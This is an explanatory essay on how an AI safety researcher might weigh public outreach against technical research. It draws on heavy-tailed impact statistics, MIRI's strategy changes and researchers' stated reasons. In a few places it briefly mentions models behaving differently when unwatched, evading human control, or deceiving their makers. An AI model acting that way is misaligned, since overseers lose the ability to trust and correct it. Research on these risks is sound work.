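# Public outreach or technical research: dividing a researcher's time when impact is uncertain

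## What is the choice, and what does it mean for impact to be skewed?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or goals that their makers did not intend. Researchers in the field can look for ways to make these systems safe, or they can explain to the public why the systems may be dangerous. The two jobs often compete for the same hours, because journalists and video makers want to hear from the researchers who understand a risk best. Dividing those hours is hard because nobody can directly observe what an hour of either job is worth, and in both a few results may matter more than all the rest combined.

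Ruth, an invented researcher, works 40 hours a week building tests that show whether a language model behaves differently when it has no sign that anyone is watching. A video channel asks her to spend ten of those hours helping with a series on AI risk. She may achieve nothing with the ten hours whichever way she spends them, but she could also help make the one video that a future minister remembers, or build the one test that every AI company adopts.

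### The kinds of work

Technical research means work on methods for making AI systems safe, or for testing whether they are. Public outreach means communicating with people outside the field, for example through videos, books, interviews, talks and open letters. Field-building means recruiting and training people to do safety work. Outreach can help with field-building, since a student who sees Ruth's video may later apply for a research post, but even a video that a million people watch may recruit nobody. A training programme for ten people is field-building but not public outreach.

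Briefing policymakers and persuading other scientists both resemble public outreach, but they differ from it in ways that matter for how Ruth divides her time. Policymakers are a small audience with the power to act. They and their staff ask follow-up questions about particular laws and objections, and a speaker who cannot answer them is of little use, so briefing them draws heavily on research knowledge. Researchers persuade other scientists mostly by presenting the research itself in papers and at conferences. Writing papers takes time, though, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes safety researchers who are reluctant to spend that time because they expect human-level AI soon.

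*You're an AI Expert—Not an Influencer*, by a physicist who left technical safety research for the campaign group ControlAI, urges AI experts to remain professionals rather than become influencers, whose audience values them for who they are. If that advice is right, the value of Ruth's outreach hours depends partly on her research hours, because her standing as an expert is what she offers viewers.

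The field arguably needs both research and outreach. A safety method protects nobody unless companies use it, and competing companies may skip an expensive one unless governments, with public support, require it. Public alarm also achieves little if nobody knows how to build a safe system. The respondents in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a study of safety experts' views, put most weight on technical solutions, a safety mindset among AI researchers, sensible regulation and a basic science of AI. Public outreach is not one of the four, though it could help bring about regulation.

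If success requires both a technical solution and its adoption, an equal improvement in the less likely one helps more. Richard Ngo, writing up a public debate with Ben Pace about careers in AI policy, traced part of their disagreement to which one each of them thought less likely. Ngo thought a solution probable but gave only about even odds that people would exercise the careful oversight that most solutions need. Pace thought a solution improbable but expected people to implement it well if anyone found it. With an invented 80% for the solution and Ngo's 50% for adoption, an extra percentage point on adoption adds 0.8 of a point to the chance of success, while an extra point on the solution adds 0.5. On Pace's view, an extra point on the solution adds more. This arithmetic leaves out how many hours it takes to gain each percentage point, which is most of Ruth's problem.

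### What an hour adds

Ruth is choosing how to spend ten hours, given everything that other people already do, rather than choosing between research and outreach as wholes. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking at the margin* describes the standard view in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. On this view, a contribution is worth what it adds to the impact already there. This is its marginal value, as opposed to the average value of all contributions. If 1,000 people have each added 10 units of value to a field and have used up its best openings, the next person may add only 2, although the average is still about 10. The next hour can therefore do more good in a neglected field than in one with an excellent record.

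Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. Effective Altruism Concepts borrows an example from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in which a surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations. The surgeon has not added 100 saved lives, because someone else would probably have taken the job and performed many of the operations. Similarly, Ruth's ten hours would add little to the video series if an equally good colleague would accept after she turned the channel down. A research result would also add little if a rival group was about to publish it. Ruth's counterfactual impact also depends on her personal fit, which is how well she can expect to do a kind of work compared with others who do it.

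Ngo uses this idea to distinguish success from impact. The world would still have had Leibniz without Newton, and MySpace without Facebook. The winner in each pair took most of the credit or the money, but the world might have looked much the same without them. So a very unequal distribution of success does not show that impact is just as unequal.

A distribution is ex post when it describes results after they are in, and ex ante when it describes what someone could have predicted beforehand. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* gives the example of a lottery, where payouts are very unequal even though every ticket had the same chance. Ruth has to choose ex ante. If luck alone decides which video or paper becomes famous, the fact that one of them will doesn't help her pick between two papers, though it still affects what the average paper is worth.

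In most real cases, success is partly predictable. Inventors in Canada could pay an assistance programme to rate their chances, and many went ahead regardless of the rating, which made the forecasts easy to check. Of the inventions with the highest rating, 55% succeeded commercially, while none with the lowest rating did. Daniel and Todd's 2021 literature review, *How much does performance differ between people?*, cites this as evidence that some foresight is possible. However, separating likely successes from hopeless cases is easier than identifying the one success that will be far larger than the others.

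### Heavy tails in numbers

Some quantities, such as height, cluster around a typical value, while others, such as city population, vary far more. Newman notes in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the tallest man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, while the largest American city had at least 150,000 times as many inhabitants as the smallest. Daniel and Todd ask the reader to picture a room that people enter one at a time. Each new tallest person will probably be a centimetre or so taller than the last. Each new richest person may be far richer than the last, and the first billionaire to enter may own more than everyone else in the room combined.

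When people call impact "skewed", they mean that it has a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few very large values make up much of the total, as with city sizes and fortunes. (Statisticians use the word for any lopsided distribution, including some without heavy tails.) In Daniel and Todd's formal test, a tail is heavy if the average amount by which values above a threshold x exceed it, E[X − x | X > x], keeps growing as x rises, whereas for heights this average shrinks.

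The formal test for a heavy tail gives only a yes or a no, which is too crude for practical purposes. Daniel and Todd recommend using the top share instead, which is the fraction of all output that comes from the best 1% or 10%. In a large meta-analysis of ordinary jobs such as cook and mail carrier, the top 1% of workers produced 3 to 3.7% of the output. Among companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator, the top 1% held more than 80% of the value. The number of papers per scientist passes the formal test, but its top share is far closer to that of the ordinary jobs than to that of the start-ups.

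The log-normal distribution makes these differences easy to calculate. A quantity is log-normal when its logarithm follows a bell curve. This tends to happen when many independent factors multiply together, because the logarithm of their product is a sum, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a bell curve. Multiplication is a plausible model for both of Ruth's options. A research result needs a good idea, a sound experiment, a clear paper and someone to use it, and if one of these is close to zero, so is the result's impact. A video needs people to click, keep watching, believe what they hear and act on it.

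The standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, alone determines how heavy the tail is. The mean is exp(σ²/2) times the median, and the top 1%'s share of the total is Φ(σ − 2.33), where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below z.

| σ | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 10% | Mean ÷ median | Best 1% start at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 22% | 1.13 | 3 times the median |
| 1 | 9% | 39% | 1.65 | 10 times the median |
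| 2 | 37% | 76% | 7.4 | 105 times the median |

When σ is 1, the top 1% of results account for about 9% of the total impact, and the mean is 1.65 times the median. When σ is 2, the top 1% account for about 37%, and 84% of results fall below the mean. The mean is then 7.4 times the median, so judging this work by a typical result would undervalue it more than sevenfold.

The first row of the table needs a qualification. Even when factors multiply, a few people or projects matter enormously only if the factors also vary a great deal. A log-normal distribution with a small spread is nearly impossible to tell from a bell curve. In the forum discussion of *How much does performance differ between people?*, a commenter simulated the product of two abilities, each following a bell curve with the mean and spread of IQ scores, and found that the top 1% accounted for only 1.6% of the total.

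In a power law, the probability of a value x is proportional to x^(−α), where α is a positive constant, so the tail has the same shape at every scale. When α is 3, a quarter of the cases above any mark also reach double that mark. In the log-normal with σ at 1, that fraction falls as the mark rises: it is about 49% at the median, 13% at ten times the median and 3% at a hundred times. Newman shows that the top fraction P of cases in a power law holds a share P^((α−2)/(α−1)) of the total. When α is 3, the top 1% hold 10% of the total, almost the same as in the log-normal with σ at 1, but the top one in a million hold more than ten times the share they would in the log-normal. When α is 2 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, so an average over past results is no guide to the next batch.

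It would help to know which shape the distribution of impact has, but this is rarely clear from the data. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman re-examined 24 data sets for which earlier papers had claimed power laws. They ruled out a power law in 7, and in all but one of the remaining 17 some other distribution fitted about as well. People in effective altruism nonetheless often speak of a "power law distribution of impact". *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power law* challenges this habit. It quotes a claim that the best intervention is 100 to almost 1,000 times as cost-effective as the least effective. Even if that is true, it does not show that impact follows a power law, since a log-normal distribution can easily produce the same ratio.

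All of these curves also leave out harm. A log-normal quantity is always positive, and top shares stop making sense once large losses cancel large gains. *How can I work on public AI safety outreach?* warns that low-quality outreach can do more harm than good, and attributes the field's past caution to fear of making a bad impression and drawing poorly directed mass attention. Research can also do harm, for instance if a safety technique makes a dangerous product easier to sell. The tail of harm may be as heavy as the tail of benefit, and there is much less data on it.

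Heavy tails alone do not settle Ruth's choice. Suppose ten hours of research and ten hours of outreach had the same mean value, but σ was 1 for one and 2 for the other. The typical result of the more skewed activity would be worth less than a quarter of the typical result of the other, so it would look like the worse use of time in most weeks despite the equal means. Citations and view counts are both very unequal, but they don't measure safety or what Ruth's own next ten hours would add.

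## How have AI safety researchers and organisations chosen?

Other people have faced Ruth's choice, and they didn't know what their next ten hours would add either. She can't tell from their decisions who was right, but most of them gave reasons, and only some of those reasons depend on technical research being close to hopeless.

### MIRI's changes of course

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has changed course several times and has usually explained why. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

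MIRI's work from about 2006 to 2012 was closer to field-building than to outreach. It mainly tried to establish communities and fields of study concerned with existential risk and better reasoning. In 2013 it turned to technical research on "agent foundations", the theory of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. Before 2023 MIRI aimed most of its outreach at people who might do technical work themselves, so it had little practice at addressing the general public when it decided to prioritise this.

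That decision followed the failure of a research programme that MIRI had begun in 2017, with more engineering in it than before. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's chief executive, wrote that the programme had "largely failed", and neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. After two years of looking for a better plan, MIRI settled in 2023 on policy, communications and research, and expected policy and communications to take priority over research. The policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and the communications work was meant to support that goal. In April 2024 Harlan Stewart, reviving MIRI's newsletter, called public communication and policy change the "new top priority".

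MIRI gave two reasons for its choice. It had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AI with general human-level abilities was nine years away. It also thought that the field, including MIRI, had made little progress on the core difficulties.

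MIRI had meanwhile become more hopeful about public opinion. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, the public and policymakers took arguments about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and his article was the magazine's most viewed page for a week. Later that year Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, opened a forum on AI by asking the participants how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI still considered its new plan, policy work, very unlikely to succeed, but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work.

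MIRI was pessimistic about finding a solution, and it didn't expect its research to make one much more likely before somebody built a dangerous system. That weakened the case for staying in research, even though an extra percentage point of probability helps more when it goes to whichever is less likely, a solution or its adoption. A halt would give researchers the time they lacked, so on MIRI's view policy work also raises the chance of a solution.

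Many comments on the announcement welcomed it, but one commenter called it "probably a net negative", predicting that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from technical research. The commenter added that the people applauding probably had no political power, but that some of them might have been useful in solving the problem. If this is right, the campaign would hold back technical research even if it never persuaded a government.

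One MIRI staff member dissented in a footnote to the update, accepting a short-term push on policy but thinking that MIRI had a greater advantage in research in the longer run. The dissenter believed that regulators, scientific advisers and decision-makers at AI companies lacked strong technical arguments for why AI is risky, and that MIRI might be unusually able to supply them. The dissenter therefore wanted more research to support regulation, such as work on safety standards, and expected more from influencing the companies over the next one to three years than from new laws.

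As part of its change in strategy, MIRI set up a technical governance research team of two people, which it planned to expand to five to eight by the end of 2024. For its public work, it mostly hired new staff rather than reassigning its researchers. In its communications strategy, MIRI reported that it is easier to explain AI risk to a good writer than to teach great writing to someone who already understands the risk. It also wanted other spokespeople because Yudkowsky's time and energy were already a bottleneck. Both points suggest that a video series needs less of a researcher's time than the researcher might be asked to give.

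MIRI took a financial risk when it shifted from alignment research to policy and communications. At the end of 2024 it expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, but it did not know whether the donors who had funded its research would also fund the new work. MIRI therefore probably did not move into outreach because money for it was easy to get, although its reserves did let it experiment. A researcher whose salary comes from a grant for one project usually has no such reserve.

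MIRI's choice is weak evidence about the value of outreach, because MIRI based it on judgements about the future rather than a comparison of results. MIRI said it was trying a wide range of articles, podcasts and interviews because it found their effects hard to measure. The public interest that encouraged this choice has also fluctuated. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes how the public moved on to using AI for work and birthday parties while Soares kept warning about extinction. A month later, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reported that anger across the political spectrum at AI companies had given campaigners a new opportunity.

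### Researchers who went public

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, has moved further from research than most. In early 2024 he left the UK government's AI Safety Institute, which he had spent six months helping to set up. He told Henri Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that he left mainly because he could not continue his public outreach there and because the institute's technical research and safety testing seemed inadequate to the risk.

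In November 2025 Krueger announced Evitable, a non-profit that aims to inform and organise the public against the race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He argued in the announcement, *AI is not inevitable*, that governments could stop the race by getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, and that the barriers to this are "political, not technical".

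Krueger has two arguments for this move. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe, and that no amount of investment is likely to change this in the foreseeable future. He said the same about controlling superintelligent AI. He also told Mattila that the source of the danger is probably more social than technical. Even if companies knew how to build AI that served human well-being, competition might push them to build AI that maximised profit instead. A technical breakthrough would not remove that pressure, so this second argument holds even if alignment proves easy.

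The first argument applies to Ruth, who builds tests. If Krueger is right, her tests will never show that a system is safe, but they could still reveal a dangerous one, and such findings are useful to campaigners. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes an event for video makers in Berkeley where the speakers discussed finding video ideas in research papers, including papers from the AI companies they want governments to restrain.

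Krueger kept his professorship, and his profile on the forum LessWrong still listed technical work in July 2025, but in 2026 he described himself as working full-time on Evitable. In its funding proposal, Evitable lists its founder's credentials as one of three things that set it apart from organisations with similar goals. It also acknowledges that its work could backfire by dividing the public along party lines or damaging the reputation of the wider AI safety community.

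Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, had even more standing. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Bengio has warned the public too, but he has also continued to do research, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that does technical safety research. MIRI thought the two men's public statements in 2023 were pivotal in getting others, including other machine learning researchers, to take the risk of extinction seriously. If so, they had an influence that few researchers could match, and they owed it to decades of scientific work.

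Some outreach takes very little of a researcher's time. In 2023 Krueger initiated a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other researchers signed it. The Center for AI Safety published it as the *Statement on AI Risk* and wrote in the introduction that severe risks can be difficult to raise, and that the statement was meant to open up discussion and make widely known how many experts are worried. Signing takes minutes, and a signature can carry the reputation a researcher has built over a whole career, though the five-hundredth name presumably adds much less than the first few famous ones.

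Jeffrey Ladish's reason for changing course comes closest to an argument about how to spend the next hour of work. He left the AI company Anthropic in 2022 to do research that would help policymakers understand how AI can evade human control, and founded the non-profit Palisade Research. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he decided a couple of years later that research on this topic was plentiful and that the field needed people to explain it. He could still think the research valuable, since he was claiming only that explanation had become scarcer. However, his claim covers one topic, and there would be little to explain in an area where nobody yet has a convincing result.

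The Berkeley event where Ladish spoke closed an eight-week fellowship for about a dozen experienced content creators, including former climate activists and a maker of videos about books. Most were new to the vocabulary of AI safety. Teaching communicators about AI is another way to address the shortage Ladish describes, and it doesn't take researchers away from research.

All of these people think the danger is severe, but according to the same newspaper report, most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. A researcher who agrees with those experts may still see a case for explaining smaller or more distant risks, but will have less reason to give up all their other work to do it.

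### Researchers who argue for technical work

Researchers who stay in research rarely publish an announcement about it, so a collection of stated reasons will contain too many from people who changed course. Richard Ngo is an exception. During a debate about pausing AI development, Ngo, in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, argued that it is unreasonable to call technical alignment hopeless, because people have often badly underestimated how far scientific knowledge would grow. He suspects that the same mistake affected work on malaria, where effective altruists promoted bednets while vaccines and gene drives may turn out to matter more. (He admits that he doesn't know much about the details.)

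Ngo accepts that public advocacy can be valuable, and says he too would like AI development to slow down. But he worries about how campaigning affects the people in the field. He thinks researchers do their best work when a problem fascinates them, and that a gloomy activist movement would attract and produce fewer such people. He also suggests that the movement might turn against useful research, and compares this to environmentalists who oppose carbon capture because it could make people feel better without solving the "real problem".

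One reply used Ngo's comparison to argue the opposite, saying that safety researchers could make steady progress and still be too late, whereas a movement like environmentalism could win national laws, international cooperation and hundreds of billions of dollars for clean technology. Ngo agreed that climate activists had done well at getting money into renewable energy. But he thought alignment research would be harder to speed up this way, because its progress is harder to measure, it is less short of funding, and the systems it studies change faster.

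Another commenter asked why faster science should be reassuring. Rapid progress is part of the danger if researchers learn how to build superintelligent AI before they learn how to align it. Ngo answered that nobody knows which problem is easier. That is a fair reply to anyone certain of doom, but it weakens his argument from history, because past scientific surprises are a reason for optimism only if future ones help alignment more than they help AI capabilities.

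Ngo worked at OpenAI when he wrote this, and he added a note saying so after a reader asked him to. None of these arguments comes from a neutral party, because a pause would have threatened OpenAI's business, and MIRI and Evitable both raise money for outreach.

*Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 experts. Eight considered technical solutions important to preventing a catastrophe, seven emphasised regulation, and two said they were not enthusiastic about regulation. These counts don't measure how common each view is in the field, because the interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion and did not ask everyone about every topic, and nobody from MIRI was available to take part.

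One of the 17, Evan Hubinger, finds it hard to imagine success without mechanistic interpretability (working out what computations a neural network performs internally). He thinks no other method can reliably rule out that a model is deceiving its makers. Krueger told the Canadian committee that interpretability is not technically adequate. Both could be right, since a method can be necessary but not good enough. How Ruth should divide her hours depends on whether more work would make interpretability good enough, and Krueger is much more pessimistic about that than Hubinger.

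In the same set of interviews, Ngo and Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, both value improving understanding but reach different conclusions. Ngo favours basic science because he thinks that understanding a problem helps in ways nobody can predict. Elmore also puts improving the world's understanding above working behind the scenes, but she most wants to educate the public, so that voters could press governments to regulate.

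Even a successful campaign for a pause would leave technical work to do. A commenter on *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* points out that buying time "bottoms out in technical research progress eventually", even if future researchers make that progress. MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, do not really dispute this. They would like humanity to enhance human intelligence first and have the smarter people work out alignment. So the disagreement is mostly about which work should come first and whether today's research will still be useful once there is more time.

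### How many people do each kind of work

Stephen McAleese estimated in 2022 that AI safety had 300 full-time equivalents in technical research and 100 in non-technical work. (Two half-time workers make one full-time equivalent.) His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put the numbers at about 600 and 500. He found organisations with the help of an AI search tool, looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn presence and published work, and then made an "intuitive guess" at its number of safety staff.

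Such guesses can be far off. McAleese estimated that Google DeepMind had 30 technical safety staff, for instance, but a reader thought the company's safety team had more than 40 people. The method also misses academics and company researchers who work on safety at organisations not known for it. The non-technical count probably includes some people who should be left out. McAleese listed 25 people at a Cambridge research centre, but an employee there thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant.

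Non-technical work has probably grown more slowly than the counts, which rose from 100 people in 2022 to 500 three years later. McAleese's own models give a growth rate of about 30% a year for non-technical staff. At that rate, a field of 500 would have had about 230 people in 2022, so much of the apparent growth may come from a more thorough search.

Technical research has kept growing too, by about 21% a year in his model. Transformer also reports that applications to MATS, which trains new safety researchers, rose roughly twentyfold in three years. This growth is some evidence against the fear that MIRI's announcement would drive people away from technical work, though the field might have grown even faster without it. The rise in applications also suggests that if Ruth is a beginner, she would be easier to replace than she might think. If she is experienced, the applicants do less to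 make her replaceable, because they need people like her to train them.

"Non-technical" does not mean public outreach. McAleese's itemised list covers 489 of the roughly 500 non-technical staff, and its categories add up as follows:

| Category | Full-time equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 223 | 46% |
| Research | 161 | 33% |
| Advocacy | 79 | 16% |
| Forecasting, watchdogs and whistleblower support | 26 | 5% |

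The governance category includes 50 people at the European AI Office, who are officials rather than campaigners. Some of the 79 advocates lobby governments rather than talk to the public. These figures give nearly eight technical researchers for every advocate, and the ratio for public outreach alone must be higher. MIRI appears in both the technical and advocacy categories, as a technical organisation of 10 people that closed in 2024 and an advocacy organisation of 5 that opened the same year.

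A separate count covers AI governance in the United States and leaves out technical research. An advocate in the field sorted people by job title, using public websites and LinkedIn profiles, and found 202.5 full-time equivalents in research and 55.75 in advocacy, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He left out the ten staff of his own organisation, which was short of money. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. He uses the figure to argue that researchers should move into advocacy, and he shares the underlying list only on request, so outsiders cannot easily check his count. By advocacy he mostly means persuading lawmakers and their staff, so the ratio is little help in judging whether too few people make videos.

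Counting researchers' part-time advocacy could change both results. The US count includes an adjustment for this. If every governance researcher spent a tenth of the week on advocacy, and was half as effective per hour as a professional, there would still be almost three researchers for every advocate. If 600 technical researchers each spent two hours of a 40-hour week on public outreach, they would add 30 full-time equivalents, more than a third of McAleese's total for advocacy. Neither count has data on how many hours researchers actually spend on advocacy or outreach.

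Independent content creators are hard to count too. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had funded 30 projects to make AI safety content by April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Video makers who accept these grants do not join a safety organisation's staff, so a count based on staff pages would miss them, even if their videos reach the most people.

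## How unequal are the results of scientific careers?

Counts of full-time staff give every researcher's year the same weight, but scientists differ greatly in how many papers they publish and how often they are cited. This affects what Ruth gives up when she takes ten hours away from research. If a few people produce most of what matters in science, her hours could be worth far more or far less than a colleague's. If luck decides who those people are, nobody can tell in advance whether her hours will be worth more or less.

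### Papers and citations

In 1926 Alfred Lotka showed that the number of chemists with N published papers was roughly proportional to 1/N². For every 100 chemists with one paper, there were about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. This is a power law with α = 2, which has no finite mean, so the pattern cannot hold for arbitrarily large numbers of papers. If nobody wrote more than 100 papers, Lotka's rule would imply that the top 1% of authors wrote about 19% of all papers.

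Delabays and Tyloo (2022), in *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of the Number of Papers within Scientific Journals*, counted how many papers each author had published in each of 14 journals, including *Nature* and *The Lancet*. The counts were heavy-tailed in every journal, but a pure power law fitted none of them, mostly because very prolific authors were rarer than it predicts. They could produce similar curves by assuming that people who have published in a journal are more likely to publish there again, and that careers end. They also found bumps in the counts for two physics journals, caused by the huge teams behind two experiments at CERN. Counting a paper once for every person who signed it can make an individual look more productive than they were.

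Daniel and Todd's review has the best collection of figures on top shares. Most of these figures come from curves fitted to the data rather than from the data themselves.

| Quantity | Share of the top 10% | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Output in jobs such as cook (recalculated) | 16% | 1.9% |
| Papers per scientist, long careers | 24% | 4.0% |
| Citations per scientist, long careers | 34% | 7.2% |
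| Papers in *Nature*, among its more frequent authors | 38% | 14% |
| Citations to papers in *Nature*, among its more cited authors | 51% | 26% |
| Founders' equity in Y Combinator companies | not given | over 80% |

The table's figure for cooks differs from the review's, which gives the top 1% in such jobs 3.7% of the output. The review's figure is probably about double what it should be. It would require the top 1% to average 3.7 times the output of an ordinary worker, but the review also reports that the top 1% start at 1.7 times the median and the top one in 10,000 at only 2.2 times. A bell curve with the spread that Daniel and Todd report gives the top 1% a share of 1.9%, and the same correction lowers their figure for jobs such as mail carrier from 3.0% to 1.5%. After the correction, the top 1% of scientists have about twice the share of the top 1% of cooks, whereas Daniel and Todd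 concluded that counts of scientific papers are barely more unequal than output in ordinary jobs.

How unequal scientific careers look depends as much on which people are included as on what is measured. Among scientists with long careers, the top 1% write 4% of the papers, but the figure is 19% under Lotka's rule, which includes everyone who published once and then stopped. Daniel and Todd also noticed that inequality often seems greater in more select groups, such as authors in *Nature*, but they don't know how general this is. Ruth should compare herself with people who do similar work and are likely to continue. The differences among them are large but not overwhelming. For example, a physicist at the 90th percentile of career citations has about one and a half times as many as one at the 80th.

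### Power law or log-normal?

O'Boyle and Aguinis claimed in 2012 that individual performance follows a power law instead of a bell curve. Their 198 samples covered 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. The claim spread well beyond psychology. A forum post, *If individual performance is Pareto distributed, how should we reform education?*, used it as a premise. In *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think*, Marritt describes how it became a management principle, used to argue that companies should rethink pay around their top performers.

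Marritt also describes a 2014 reply by Beck, Beatty and Sackett, which argues that published researchers and professional athletes are already the best of a much larger group. Someone who samples only the top of a bell curve will get lopsided data, even though the full population has no heavy tail. In Daniel and Todd's benchmarks, if we keep only the upper half of a bell curve and measure from its centre, the top 1% hold 3.6% of the total, close to the 4.0% for papers per scientist. Selection explains career citations less well. Cutting the bell curve further out brings the remainder closer to an exponential distribution, but even there the top 1% hold only 5.6%, compared with 7.2% for citations.

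Fitting better than a bell curve is also weak evidence for a power law, because almost any lopsided curve would fit better too. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) compared seven distributions on 229 samples with about 625,000 people. A curve with an exponential tail, which falls away faster than a power law, fit best in 75% of the samples. This result helped overturn Aguinis's own earlier conclusion. Joo and colleagues link the exponential tail to people adding to their output steadily but at different rates. Under a log-normal, past success would instead make each later gain larger, and under a power law a few people would make enormous, unpredictable jumps. Daniel and Todd give this literature little weight because they doubt the statistical methods behind its more specific claims.

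Power laws and log-normals are hard to tell apart for a mathematical reason. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line with slope −α. A log-normal is a curve, and at a value x its slope is

−1 − ln(x/m)/σ²,

where m is the median. When σ is 2, the slope changes only from about −1.6 at ten times the median to −2.2 at a hundred times. In a sample of 1,000 people, about 125 would lie beyond the first of these marks and only 11 beyond the second. A statistician would have to detect a slight bend from a handful of people, whose exact positions owe a lot to chance. Sinatra and colleagues, whose data on physicists supply the career figures in the table, assumed log-normals and did not test other heavy-tailed curves.

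Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis (2026), in *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors*, compared distributions on five main data sets: the victories of German fighter aces in the Second World War, the grant awards of American biologists and computer scientists, and the medals of American swimmers and French fencers. A log-normal adapted to whole numbers fit all five better than either a power law or a thin-tailed geometric distribution. When they divided the data by period, a power law sometimes fit best, as it did for American swimmers from 1980 to 2016, the era of Michael Phelps. The geometric distribution fit best for biologists who entered the grant system in 1996–2000, while the budget of the National Institutes of Health was roughly doubling.

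Zhukov and colleagues read the log-normal as a sign of "Relative-Fairness", meaning tough competition in which skill has repeated chances to accumulate. But their procedure favours the log-normal. For each data set they chose the largest portion of people that a log-normal could describe, usually the top 80%, and compared all three curves there. People who claim a power law usually claim it only for the far end of the data. Even a perfect log-normal fit would not show that skill caused it, since the effects of lucky breaks can multiply too.

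Ruth can ignore this dispute for most purposes, because both curves can give the same top 1% share. It matters for anyone who extrapolates to a career more extreme than any in the data.

### A personal factor and a random draw

Sinatra and colleagues (2016) built a model of individual papers to find out how much of the inequality is due to ability. They started with over 450,000 papers published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010. From the authors, they selected 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, with at least ten papers and at least one in every five-year period. They measured each paper's impact by how many citations it had ten years after publication.

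In the model, a paper's citations are

c = Q × p.

Q belongs to the scientist and stays the same for a whole career. The other factor, p, represents luck, and every paper gets a fresh draw from a distribution that is the same for everyone. A scientist who writes N papers therefore ends up with Q × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) citations. Sinatra and colleagues assumed that Q, p and N are all log-normal and that luck is independent of the other two. Daniel and Todd worked out how far the best cases exceed the median in the fitted model:

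| | Best 10% start at | Best 1% start at |
|---|---|---|
| Luck of one paper, p | 3.4 times the median | 9.4 times |
| Number of papers, N | 2.1 times | 3.8 times |
| Personal factor, Q | 1.8 times | 2.9 times |
| Citations over a career | 3.1 times | 7.5 times |

Luck accounts for about four fifths of the variance in the logarithm of a paper's citations. If a physicist with a median Q and another at the 99th percentile each write one paper, the first physicist's paper will get more citations about 22% of the time.

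Luck mostly averages out over a career. The median physicist in the sample wrote about 28 papers, and over that many papers luck typically changes the total by only about a quarter. Daniel and Todd conclude that physicists' career totals differ mainly because of Q. Judging by the fitted numbers, though, the number of papers (N) seems to matter at least as much, because doubling either N or Q doubles the expected total, and N varies more than Q.

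Sinatra and colleagues also tried a model in which everybody has the same Q, and the data ruled it out. Some scientists consistently get more citations per paper than others, but this doesn't show that Q is talent. A large subfield, a famous laboratory, well-known co-authors or a reputation that began with one lucky paper could also raise the citations of everything a person writes. Q includes any of these effects that last. Because the sample leaves out everyone who gave up early, it provides little evidence about how luck affects who gets to have a career at all.

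The model also implies that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be any paper in the sequence, and the data support this. Suppose Ruth expects to write 20 papers, and outreach would take the time she needs for five of them. If she can't tell which projects are promising, she has a one in four chance of losing what would have been her most-cited paper. If she can tell which projects are weak and drops those, the risk is smaller. Doing the outreach early or late in her career adds no further penalty.

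### Hot streaks

In *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017), Liu, Wang, Sinatra and colleagues studied 20,040 scientists, 3,480 artists and 6,233 film directors. They confirmed that a person's best, second-best and third-best works each fall at a random point in the career, but found that these works tend to fall close together. A scientist's two most-cited papers came one right after the other 1.57 times as often as they did when the researchers shuffled the order of the papers.

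One model replaces the constant personal factor with one that can rise for a while. The logarithm of a paper's citations follows a bell curve around the scientist's usual level, except during a hot streak, when the centre of the curve moves up. After the streak, it returns to about where it was. When the model was fitted to real careers, 90% of the scientists had at least one streak, and 68% of those had exactly one. Streaks most often lasted about 3.7 years, and the median streak took up a fifth of the career. They began at random points, which explains how a scientist's best papers can cluster while each of them still falls at a random place in the career.

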